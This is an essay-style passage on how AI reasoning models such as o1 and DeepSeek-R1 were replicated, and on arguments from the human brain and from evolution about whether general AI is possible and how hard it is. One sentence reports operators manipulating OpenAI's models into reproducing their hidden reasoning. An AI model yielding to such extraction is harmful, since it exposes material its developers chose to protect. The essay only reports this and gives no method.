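OpenAI's o1 is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the improvement came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and scores rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. So rivals learned the general approach as well as the result. But OpenAI kept the training procedure secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage.

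The press had reported rumours of a reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023, but public attempts to copy it surged only after people could see o1 work. By December 2024, *o1-Coder* (2024), itself an attempt at replication, listed fifteen other projects. One was from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview model that it said matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. The full R1 followed in January and solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2 per cent for o1 at the time.

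Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they did it. They began with a base model that solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems. The model wrote sixteen answers to each training question, and a program rewarded those that had the right final result and the required format. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen answers are right and, counting only correctness, score 1 while the others score 0, the right answers have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. After 10,400 rounds, the model, now called R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent of the AIME problems. To make R1, the researchers went back to the base model and trained it first on examples of R1-Zero's reasoning that people had helped to edit,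 then with more reinforcement learning and further examples.

If all sixteen answers are wrong, there are no differences in correctness to learn from, much as when DeepMind's Pong program lost every game 21–0. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models did not meaningfully improve their results on the AIME. A company with only such models could have known everything OpenAI announced and still made no meaningful progress.

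DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. It had published the advantage formula in early 2024, months before o1, and its large base model was its own work. But it still had to find out which kind of reinforcement learning to use. Guo and colleagues tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and they tried a tree search inspired by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, but neither worked well enough in large-scale training. Nathan Lambert observed in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that attempts to replicate o1 had generally moved away from explicit search, which researchers could not have known to do just from o1's existence.

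OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek also had another kind of help. In a memo reported by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was using *distillation*, or training on another model's outputs, to "free-ride" on American work. DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but they acknowledge that the web pages used for the base model included many answers from OpenAI's models.

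DeepSeek also tried its method on a small mathematics model from August 2024, too early for its training data to include any of o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard version. This is good evidence that the method works without copying. But 22.3 per cent is far below R1's score, so the result does not show how much the OpenAI text in the base model's data contributed to R1.

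### Why some delays are short

Wiener's condition held in both cases where the delay was short. American physicists built the bomb from materials and theories that Soviet physicists also had or could get, and OpenAI trained o1 with methods that DeepSeek was already using. Birds fly with muscle and feathers, and the Sun fuses hydrogen under its own gravity, so people who wanted to imitate them had to find another way to get the same result.

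A human-made example isn't always enough, however. Chinese porcelain had reached Europe by the fourteenth century, but Europeans didn't learn to make true porcelain until about 1708. They had kilns and skilled potters, but they didn't know which clay to use or how hot to fire it, and they couldn't find out by looking at a finished cup.

A working AI model is more useful to imitators than a cup is, because anyone with access can ask it questions and train another model on the answers. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) reports that a model trained this way had surpassed o1-preview by November 2024. Hiding a model's reasoning makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning.

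When one group succeeds soon after another, the first group's example can also look more useful than it was. During the Second World War, three military projects kept apart by secrecy ran into an equation of a type that Wiener had helped to solve. The results had to be discovered the equivalent of three separate times before all three projects had them. People with the same training and tools often reach the same result at about the same time, with or without an example. DeepSeek might have built something like R1 in 2025 even if OpenAI had never released o1, and nobody can say how much, if at all, o1 sped it up.

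By these comparisons, the human brain is one of the less helpful examples, since it grows from living cells and no engineer can make one with the tools used to build computers. An AGI built by one company would be far more useful to that company's rivals, who would have similar chips and training methods and would learn something new from its existence. The benefits Wiener described come from a change of mind, like the one at Farm Hall, but AI researchers have known about the brain since before their field began. The brain therefore gives no further encouragement to anyone who already believes that machines can have general intelligence.

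## From the human brain to the possibility of a thinking machine

The belief that machines can have general intelligence usually rests on an argument from the brain with four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Their brains produce it.
3. The brain is a physical system.
4. A computer can reproduce whatever matters in the working of that system.

If all four are true, a computer could have general intelligence. Only the last premise mentions computers, so it carries most of the weight.

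### How general people are

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that people do not have general intelligence. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He thinks no unaided person could learn to recover passwords from the sound of typing or estimate what a speaker's face looks like from their voice, both of which programs can already do.

He also quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, whose wiring suits images in which neighbouring points arrive side by side. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as it otherwise would have.

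In December 2025 LeCun again denied that general intelligence exists. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that a general one could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues sided with LeCun, answering that even in ideal conditions the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, according to a later article in The Decoder.

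LeCun's surgical example fits both views. The visual part of the brain is specialised and could not overcome the effects of the surgery on its own. But people could still solve the problem with a computer. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a programmer who knew about the surgery could work out which fibres belong together from how often they are active at the same time.

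In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) sets out mathematical conditions for generality. One is that a system scores at least θ on a randomly chosen task with probability at least 1 − δ. Whether a system meets this condition depends on the mix of tasks. A system that is good at chess and bad at cooking passes when every task is chess and fails when every task is cooking. Calling a system "general" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the tasks. Majumdar rejects "human-level" as a definition for similar reasons, since people differ from one another and each is suited to a narrow range of tasks.

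Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, which is more than the proof supports. The proof requires moving a share of the probability larger than δ onto a task that the system fails. Suppose δ is 5 per cent and the system currently fails 1 per cent of tasks. It will keep meeting the condition until a change moves more than 4 per cent of the probability onto tasks it fails.

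The argument from the brain still holds if its conclusion covers the same tasks as its first premise. The argument is then that people can do a certain range of intellectual work, so a computer could do that work too. The brain is not an example of Yampolskiy's universal learner, so its existence does not show that such a learner is possible. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) avoids this problem by using the abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard. It proposes giving machines the tests psychologists use on people and combining the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

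### Bodies, and other kinds of machine

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the premise that the brain alone produces intelligence. She calls it a fallacy found in almost all AI research, and quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker: "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." If she is right, the premise should mention the whole body and perhaps its surroundings. These are physical too, so the argument still holds, but a computer might have to reproduce much more than a brain, or control a robot.

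Amadeus Pagel, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that computers could think because brains do. Pagel argues that something's existence doesn't prove it could have come about in any other way, so the brain's existence doesn't strictly prove even that a brain could grow in a vat. Pagel also argues that brains and computers differ in so many ways that no attribute of a brain shows that a computer could have it too.

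The existence of the human brain does not by itself prove that a machine could think. Birds fly and lay eggs, and nobody could have learned just by watching them that a machine could fly but not lay eggs. Engineers needed a theory of what flight depends on, which includes the shape and speed of a wing but not feathers. The argument from the brain needs a similar theory of intelligence. The usual one is that intelligence depends on processing information, which computers can also do.

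### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed a limit on what any method of calculation can do. In Turing's version, an idealised computer with unlimited memory can carry out every procedure a person could carry out by following rules mechanically. This leaves open whether a brain does anything other than follow such procedures.

*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) restates the Church-Turing thesis as a claim about physics: "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer. The computer must work by finite means, so each step involves only a finite part of it and follows a rule that someone could write down. A simulation is perfect if every possible result has the same probability for the computer as for the system, so that no experiment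 on inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics. A classical pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range, and there are more such angles than finite descriptions to give a computer, so the machine can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. A quantum computer would do some tasks faster than an ordinary one, but both can compute the same functions of whole numbers.

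Deutsch presented the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. He saw nothing contradictory in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. If a well-tested theory implied that such a device could exist, the principle would be false. Roger Penrose, who submitted Deutsch's paper to the Royal Society, later argued that human understanding depends on a process that no Turing machine can compute. Deutsch disagrees, and he wrote in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that most researchers in the quantum theory of computation do too.

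In that essay Deutsch wrote that AGI "must be possible", because some program could imitate any physical object in as much detail as desired, given enough time and memory. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody was close to knowing how brains do what they do. He thought researchers were looking for AGI in the wrong way.

AGI needs much less than a perfect simulation of a brain. People stay intelligent through a mild fever or a glass of wine, so small errors in how a brain works can't matter much. Pagel objects that computers can't perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Suppose errors in forecasting its motion grow tenfold every second. Someone who measures its starting angle to within a millionth of a degree can forecast it to within a degree for six seconds, and each further second requires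 another decimal place in the measurement. Once the forecast fails, the simulation no longer matches the original pendulum, but it still moves as a double pendulum could. Similarly, a simulated person would not have to say exactly what the original would have said, only something equally intelligent.

Pagel adds that a simulation is normally a model for understanding something, not a replacement for it. This is true of a simulated storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. But intellectual work produces information, so a good enough simulation of somebody doing the work also does the work. A simulated chess player makes real moves, and a simulated accountant's totals would be as useful as anyone else's. Whether the simulation would be conscious is a separate question.

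### Above the human level

The brain is an example of human-level intelligence and nothing higher, so any argument that machines could go further needs another premise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the brain works under specific limits, such as its number of cells, its energy supply and the speed of its signals, some or all of which need not apply to other systems. He also cites the differences in ability between people and between species, and the machines that already outperform people at particular tasks.

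Yampolskiy lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: thinking faster than people, working together in greater numbers, and having thoughts of a quality that no person could have. If a program could do a mathematician's work at a mathematician's pace, a computer ten times as fast could do ten years of it in one, and a thousand copies could divide up a large project. So the first two forms follow from the argument about the brain, as long as more and faster computers are available.

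Higher quality doesn't follow in this way. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote that there is "no a priori reason" to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, as saying that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Both remarks count against assuming that intelligence stops at the human level, but they aren't evidence of how far above it a machine could go.

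### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical and describe themselves as strict materialists, but they hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence. In their view, computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person.

They describe the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle as a conjecture about physics, and they think modern physics doesn't support it. They add that the principle concerns what a computer could do once given the right equations and starting conditions. For a brain, this would mean specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events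 and could not predict an open environment.

The missing equations are a serious obstacle to building an AGI by simulating the physics of a brain. They make the program hard to find, but they don't rule out its existence, and Landgrebe and Smith write that their position is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Although they call AGI impossible, they mainly deny that people could ever find out how to build one.

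It is also unclear why a machine would need to predict an open environment, since people can't predict theirs. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to unpredictable events without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. A simulated brain would presumably do the same. Landgrebe and Smith need a separate reason to think that nobody could produce such a machine by any method, including methods that don't begin with equations for a brain.

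### Learning from a past that doesn't repeat

Their reason comes from the theory of *ergodic* processes. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that could have happened. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of these numbers is 1.05, so the average over all possible histories grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If a player starts with £100, the average over all possible histories is about £13,150 after 100 rounds, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52p.

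Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training chooses a model f that makes its average error on n examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer to xᵢ is from the right answer, yᵢ. With enough examples, a small average error suggests that the model will also do well on new cases, but only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so new cases never come from quite the same distribution as earlier ones, and that success in training therefore doesn't guarantee success on new cases.

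There is no guarantee, but a system may work without one. People also learn from a limited past and have no guarantee about the future. A non-ergodic process can still be possible to model, since a three-line program can simulate Peters's gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. Their case therefore depends on how much regularity there is in the situations people face and whether training can find it, which experiments can test.

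### The attack on benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI companies report scores, are poor experiments of this kind. Besides the faults in SWE-bench Verified, they cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer programming test that uses private code the models are unlikely to have seen. When it came out, leading models solved about 23 per cent of its problems, while comparable models solved over 70 per cent of those in the older test. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the new problems were also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap.

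Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems with other evaluations. Some commercial models could guess the text of wrong options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Models that grade other models tend to prefer longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

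A flawed test can't establish that a model has an ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing either, and they say it would be a mistake to treat the faults as confirmation that AGI is impossible. They also predict that on fresh tests, machines will fail to "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are the pieces of text that a language model handles.

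### Results that no training data contained

A proof that nobody had found before 2026 is a sequence of this sort. AI systems produced many that year, including the proof that five colours are not enough for the plane and, in November, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No model could have memorised these proofs, and a proof's length or confident wording doesn't make it more likely to pass a proof checker.

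These results refute the prediction about unfamiliar sequences if it applies to every subject. But the rules of mathematics stay the same, and Landgrebe and Smith mainly have in mind conversation and other open-ended situations in which the rules change.

Road traffic is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith mean, since it involves weather, roadworks and other people. In Waymo's published comparisons, its driverless cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that driving is one narrow skill and that they allow for partial models of complex systems. They can keep their thesis this way, but only by conceding that a trained system can remain reliable in an environment that nobody has fully modelled. They would then have to explain why the same could not happen for many more skills.

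### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI exists

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) noted that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. These commercial interests are a reason to judge the claim by the evidence rather than the announcements.

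AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition or a test. It compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. No test is generally accepted, and nobody had tried Astra on several of them. In one test, proposed by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a system should complete at least eight of ten very different tasks.

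The most relevant result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96 per cent of the levels it used fewer actions than the median person. The difference between the scores suggests that Astra could solve most of the puzzles but needed a way to retain its reasoning.

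Astra's other scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Information Age reported that ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the publication that there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

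Others would have accepted much weaker models as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a language model can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if it does many of them badly. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors reach a similar view by comparing large language models (LLMs) with individual people, none of whom knows everything. Chen told Erika Johnson of UC San Diego that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

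A critic quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* thought that Chen's group had dealt with autonomy too quickly. The group grants that models don't form their own goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. The comparison works for answering questions, but less well for jobs such as running a laboratory, where much of the work is deciding what to do next without being asked.

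Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from far less. This is a higher standard than the human brain meets.

### Whether machines have replaced the brain as the example

A computer that can do something is better evidence that computers can do it than a brain is. We don't need Deutsch's principle to show that a machine could find a deep mathematical proof or work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle, because machines have done both. For these abilities, the four-premise argument is unnecessary, and Pagel's objection no longer applies because the example is already a computer.

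Separate systems with different skills don't automatically add up to one general system. AGI Society makes this point about the proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a computer-checkable form. Waymo's cars are another example, since they drive but don't prove theorems. Yampolskiy answers that an AI can contain many programs and choose between them, whereas people can't use one another's brains this way. That seems right for skills that work independently, but many jobs need several skills at once, as when a doctor notices that a patient is frightened and changes the order of the questions.

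Agüera y Arcas and Chen consider today's machines working examples of general intelligence. Under Hassabis's definition, which requires every cognitive ability that people have, the brain is still the only complete example. But the argument from the brain has less to prove than it did when Deutsch wrote in 2012, because it now has to cover only the abilities that no machine has yet shown, such as learning a new job over several months from a few colleagues and a modest number of mistakes.

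## From evolution's success to how hard the problem is for engineers

The argument from the brain is only that a machine could have general intelligence. A related argument, based on how the brain came about, is that building such a machine is not too hard. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding. Engineers have some of both, so they can probably produce it too, and much faster.

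Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford, gave an early version of the argument from evolution in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He described octopuses, crows and elephants as separate cases of intelligence, and wrote that such examples should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He thought the main thing missing was computing power, since computers were about a million times slower than a human nervous system. He spelled out the inference in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), arguing that if something is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature either, so matching anything that evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task".

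In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply filed under his initials, Moravec's adviser John McCarthy doubted that the existing ideas in AI would be enough, even with a thousand times more computing power than Moravec wanted. But he thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked this would take breakthroughs worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Evolution's success is compatible with both men's views, because it doesn't show whether engineers are short of computing power or of ideas.

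The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity* (2010): evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, we can do it before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, unless a disaster or deliberate decision stops the work. He found the argument plausible, but noted that one could object that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, which has turned out to be the hardest objection to dismiss.

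### Two versions of the argument

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom separate two arguments that are easy to confuse. They call one the *argument from problem difficulty*:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely hard for engineers.
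4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

"Not hard for evolution" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life end up with intelligence.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* uses the premises about evolution but not the ones about engineers' skill. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that repeatedly makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the ones that score best. The argument relies on the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past, and in effect treats evolution as a method for producing intelligence.

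Nobody in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also grant that engineers will soon solve any problem that isn't extremely hard for them. This may grant too much, since physicists have been working towards fusion power for most of a century. The rest of each argument needs more defence.

### Why engineers might not find it easier

Some things are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. People can plan, use theory and make large jumps from one design to another, whereas in evolution every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. McCarthy made a similar point in 1976 when he wrote that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

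In other cases, engineers can't yet match evolution. For example, they can't build a machine that finds its own fuel and reproduces, as a housefly does. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and huge populations, while a research project has a few decades and a limited budget. To know whether intelligence is more like supersonic flight or a housefly, we have to look at how AI research is going.

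Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that the step from evolution to engineers needs support from outside the argument. One possible source is AI researchers' record of finding clever new methods. But people who are confident enough in those researchers don't need the argument, because they would expect success even on a problem that was extremely hard for evolution. Learning that evolution succeeded also does little to persuade people who have no confidence in the researchers. The argument can only sway people in between, who think engineers are probably better than evolution at this kind of problem but don't know how hard the problem is.

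### The cost of running evolution again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms avoids this difficulty because it relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power would be needed.

They assumed that an engineer could skip everything before the first nervous systems. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody needs to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. That leaves less than a billion years of evolution. Testing each candidate takes the most computation, because it means simulating the candidate's brain as it develops, learns and acts, so they counted neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and allowing a further factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were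 fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons at normal speed would therefore take 10²⁸ operations a second. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster, at 10³⁷ operations a second. The answer depends heavily on how much detail the simulation needs:

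| Model | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed neuron with many separate parts | 1 to 10 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although their own inputs put the low end at 10³⁴.

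The fastest supercomputer Shulman and Bostrom could cite, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations a second. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have several hundred thousand chips, each capable of a few thousand trillion operations a second, or very roughly 10²¹ in all. Some of that increase comes from using less precise arithmetic and spending far more money. Even so, such a data centre is about 10¹⁶ times too slow for the simulation with very simple neurons. Shulman and Bostrom noted that ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, closing the gap would take a little over a century.

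Engineers could run a far more efficient process than natural selection. Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. A more intelligent animal may be selected against because its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature. Natural selection also has to remove the same lethal mutations each time they recur. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, using a graded series of tests, and could get a population improving again after it had stalled.

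Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would save, but suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If it saved 5 orders of magnitude, the data centre would still be 10¹¹ times too slow. If it saved 25, the job would need only 10¹² operations a second, which an ordinary laptop can do. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the saving, which nobody knows how to estimate.

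Too few creatures have ever lived for evolution to have been a blind search. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum of between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long can be written in about 10⁶⁰ ways, and animal genomes have millions or billions of letters. Partly successful creatures must therefore have left descendants that improved on them. However, Baum's calculation covers only one planet. If life arose on a vast number of planets, intelligence could have appeared on one of them mostly by luck.

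### The missing environment

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world. It is one of her *biological anchors*, which use quantities in biology to estimate how much computation AI needs. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes this anchor as covering the nervous systems of all animals from the first neurons to modern humans, and puts the total at about 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's 10³⁷ operations a second for a year comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴, or about 3,000 times as many. A data centre running at 10²¹ operations a second would take about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

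Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to calculate a maximum number of operations from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the energy efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using that of the whole body. These figures look too low to be true maximums. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, all the sunlight reaching Earth over a billion years could power more than 10⁴⁷ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt presumably assumed that very little of this energy goes into computing.

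The forecaster Nuño Sempere raises a more serious objection, that the anchor leaves out the environment. Animals evolved in a world that already had weather, food, predators and physics, but a simulation would have to compute them. Spread over a billion years, Cotra's total is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second. Using one operation a second for each molecule in half a glass of water would take as much computation as simulating every nervous system on Earth.

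Shulman and Bostrom expect that a simplified world, built to reward abstract reasoning, would work better than a copy of nature, and nobody thinks the simulation would have to follow every molecule. Programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as board games. Shulman and Bostrom also considered putting the evolving minds into robots, which would avoid the need to simulate physics. But robots can't live faster than animals do, so important stages of evolution could take millions of years. How simple the environment could be is an open question. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to develop Sempere's objection and found it hard to make progress. Simulating the environment might take a negligible amount of computation, or more than everything else combined.

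### What luck could hide

All these figures depend on the assumption that evolution on one planet is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. (The universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see for this to happen anywhere, but it may be.) The inhabitants of that planet would find from their history that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life.

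This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. Shulman illustrates it by comparing intelligence with sonar, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by echoes. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it isn't that hard to evolve. But we could only find ourselves on a planet with intelligence, however hard it was to evolve, so our existence alone can't support the premise that producing us was not hard.

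If Earth was lucky to evolve intelligence, repeating evolution would also take more computation. Engineers who wanted a good chance of success might have to simulate evolution on a million planets, or on 10¹⁰⁰⁰, instead of one.

### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms.

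Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called the reference class. If that class contains everyone in the rooms, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number, because somebody wakes up either way. You then learn that your number is between 1 and 10. That was certain if the coin landed heads but had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

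Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Before you see your number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your number is 10 or less exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are, so our existence is no evidence of how hard it was. Under SIA, theories on which intelligence is common become much more probable, because they imply many more observers like us. Even someone who initially thought the other evidence favoured the view that evolving intelligence is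 extremely hard by a trillion trillion to one would end up almost certain that this view was false.

Given what we observe, SIA favours the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, rather than as easy as possible. If intelligence usually appeared early, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and if civilisations were common, one might already have colonised Earth. But it is odd to reach such a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Supporters of SIA accept this, but many others see it as a reason to reject the assumption.

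A related dispute concerns the origin of life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we were certain to observe life on Earth whether or not life starts easily, so observing it isn't evidence either way. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Daniel Whitmire replies that we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it began. It was more likely if life starts easily, so its existence supports that theory. But with enough planets, life was bound to begin on some of them under either theory, and any observers would find themselves on one of those. Whitmire's reply therefore works only if the evidence is that life began on this particular planet, not just that it began somewhere.

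### Octopuses and crows

People who reject SIA need evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would see. Our existence requires intelligence to have evolved once, among our own ancestors, but not in other branches of the family tree. When separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, biologists call it *convergent evolution*, and Moravec's argument relied heavily on it.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large brains, remember what they learn and use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl several times, retreating to its den in between, and finally pulls out the cork and eats the lobster. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million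 years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

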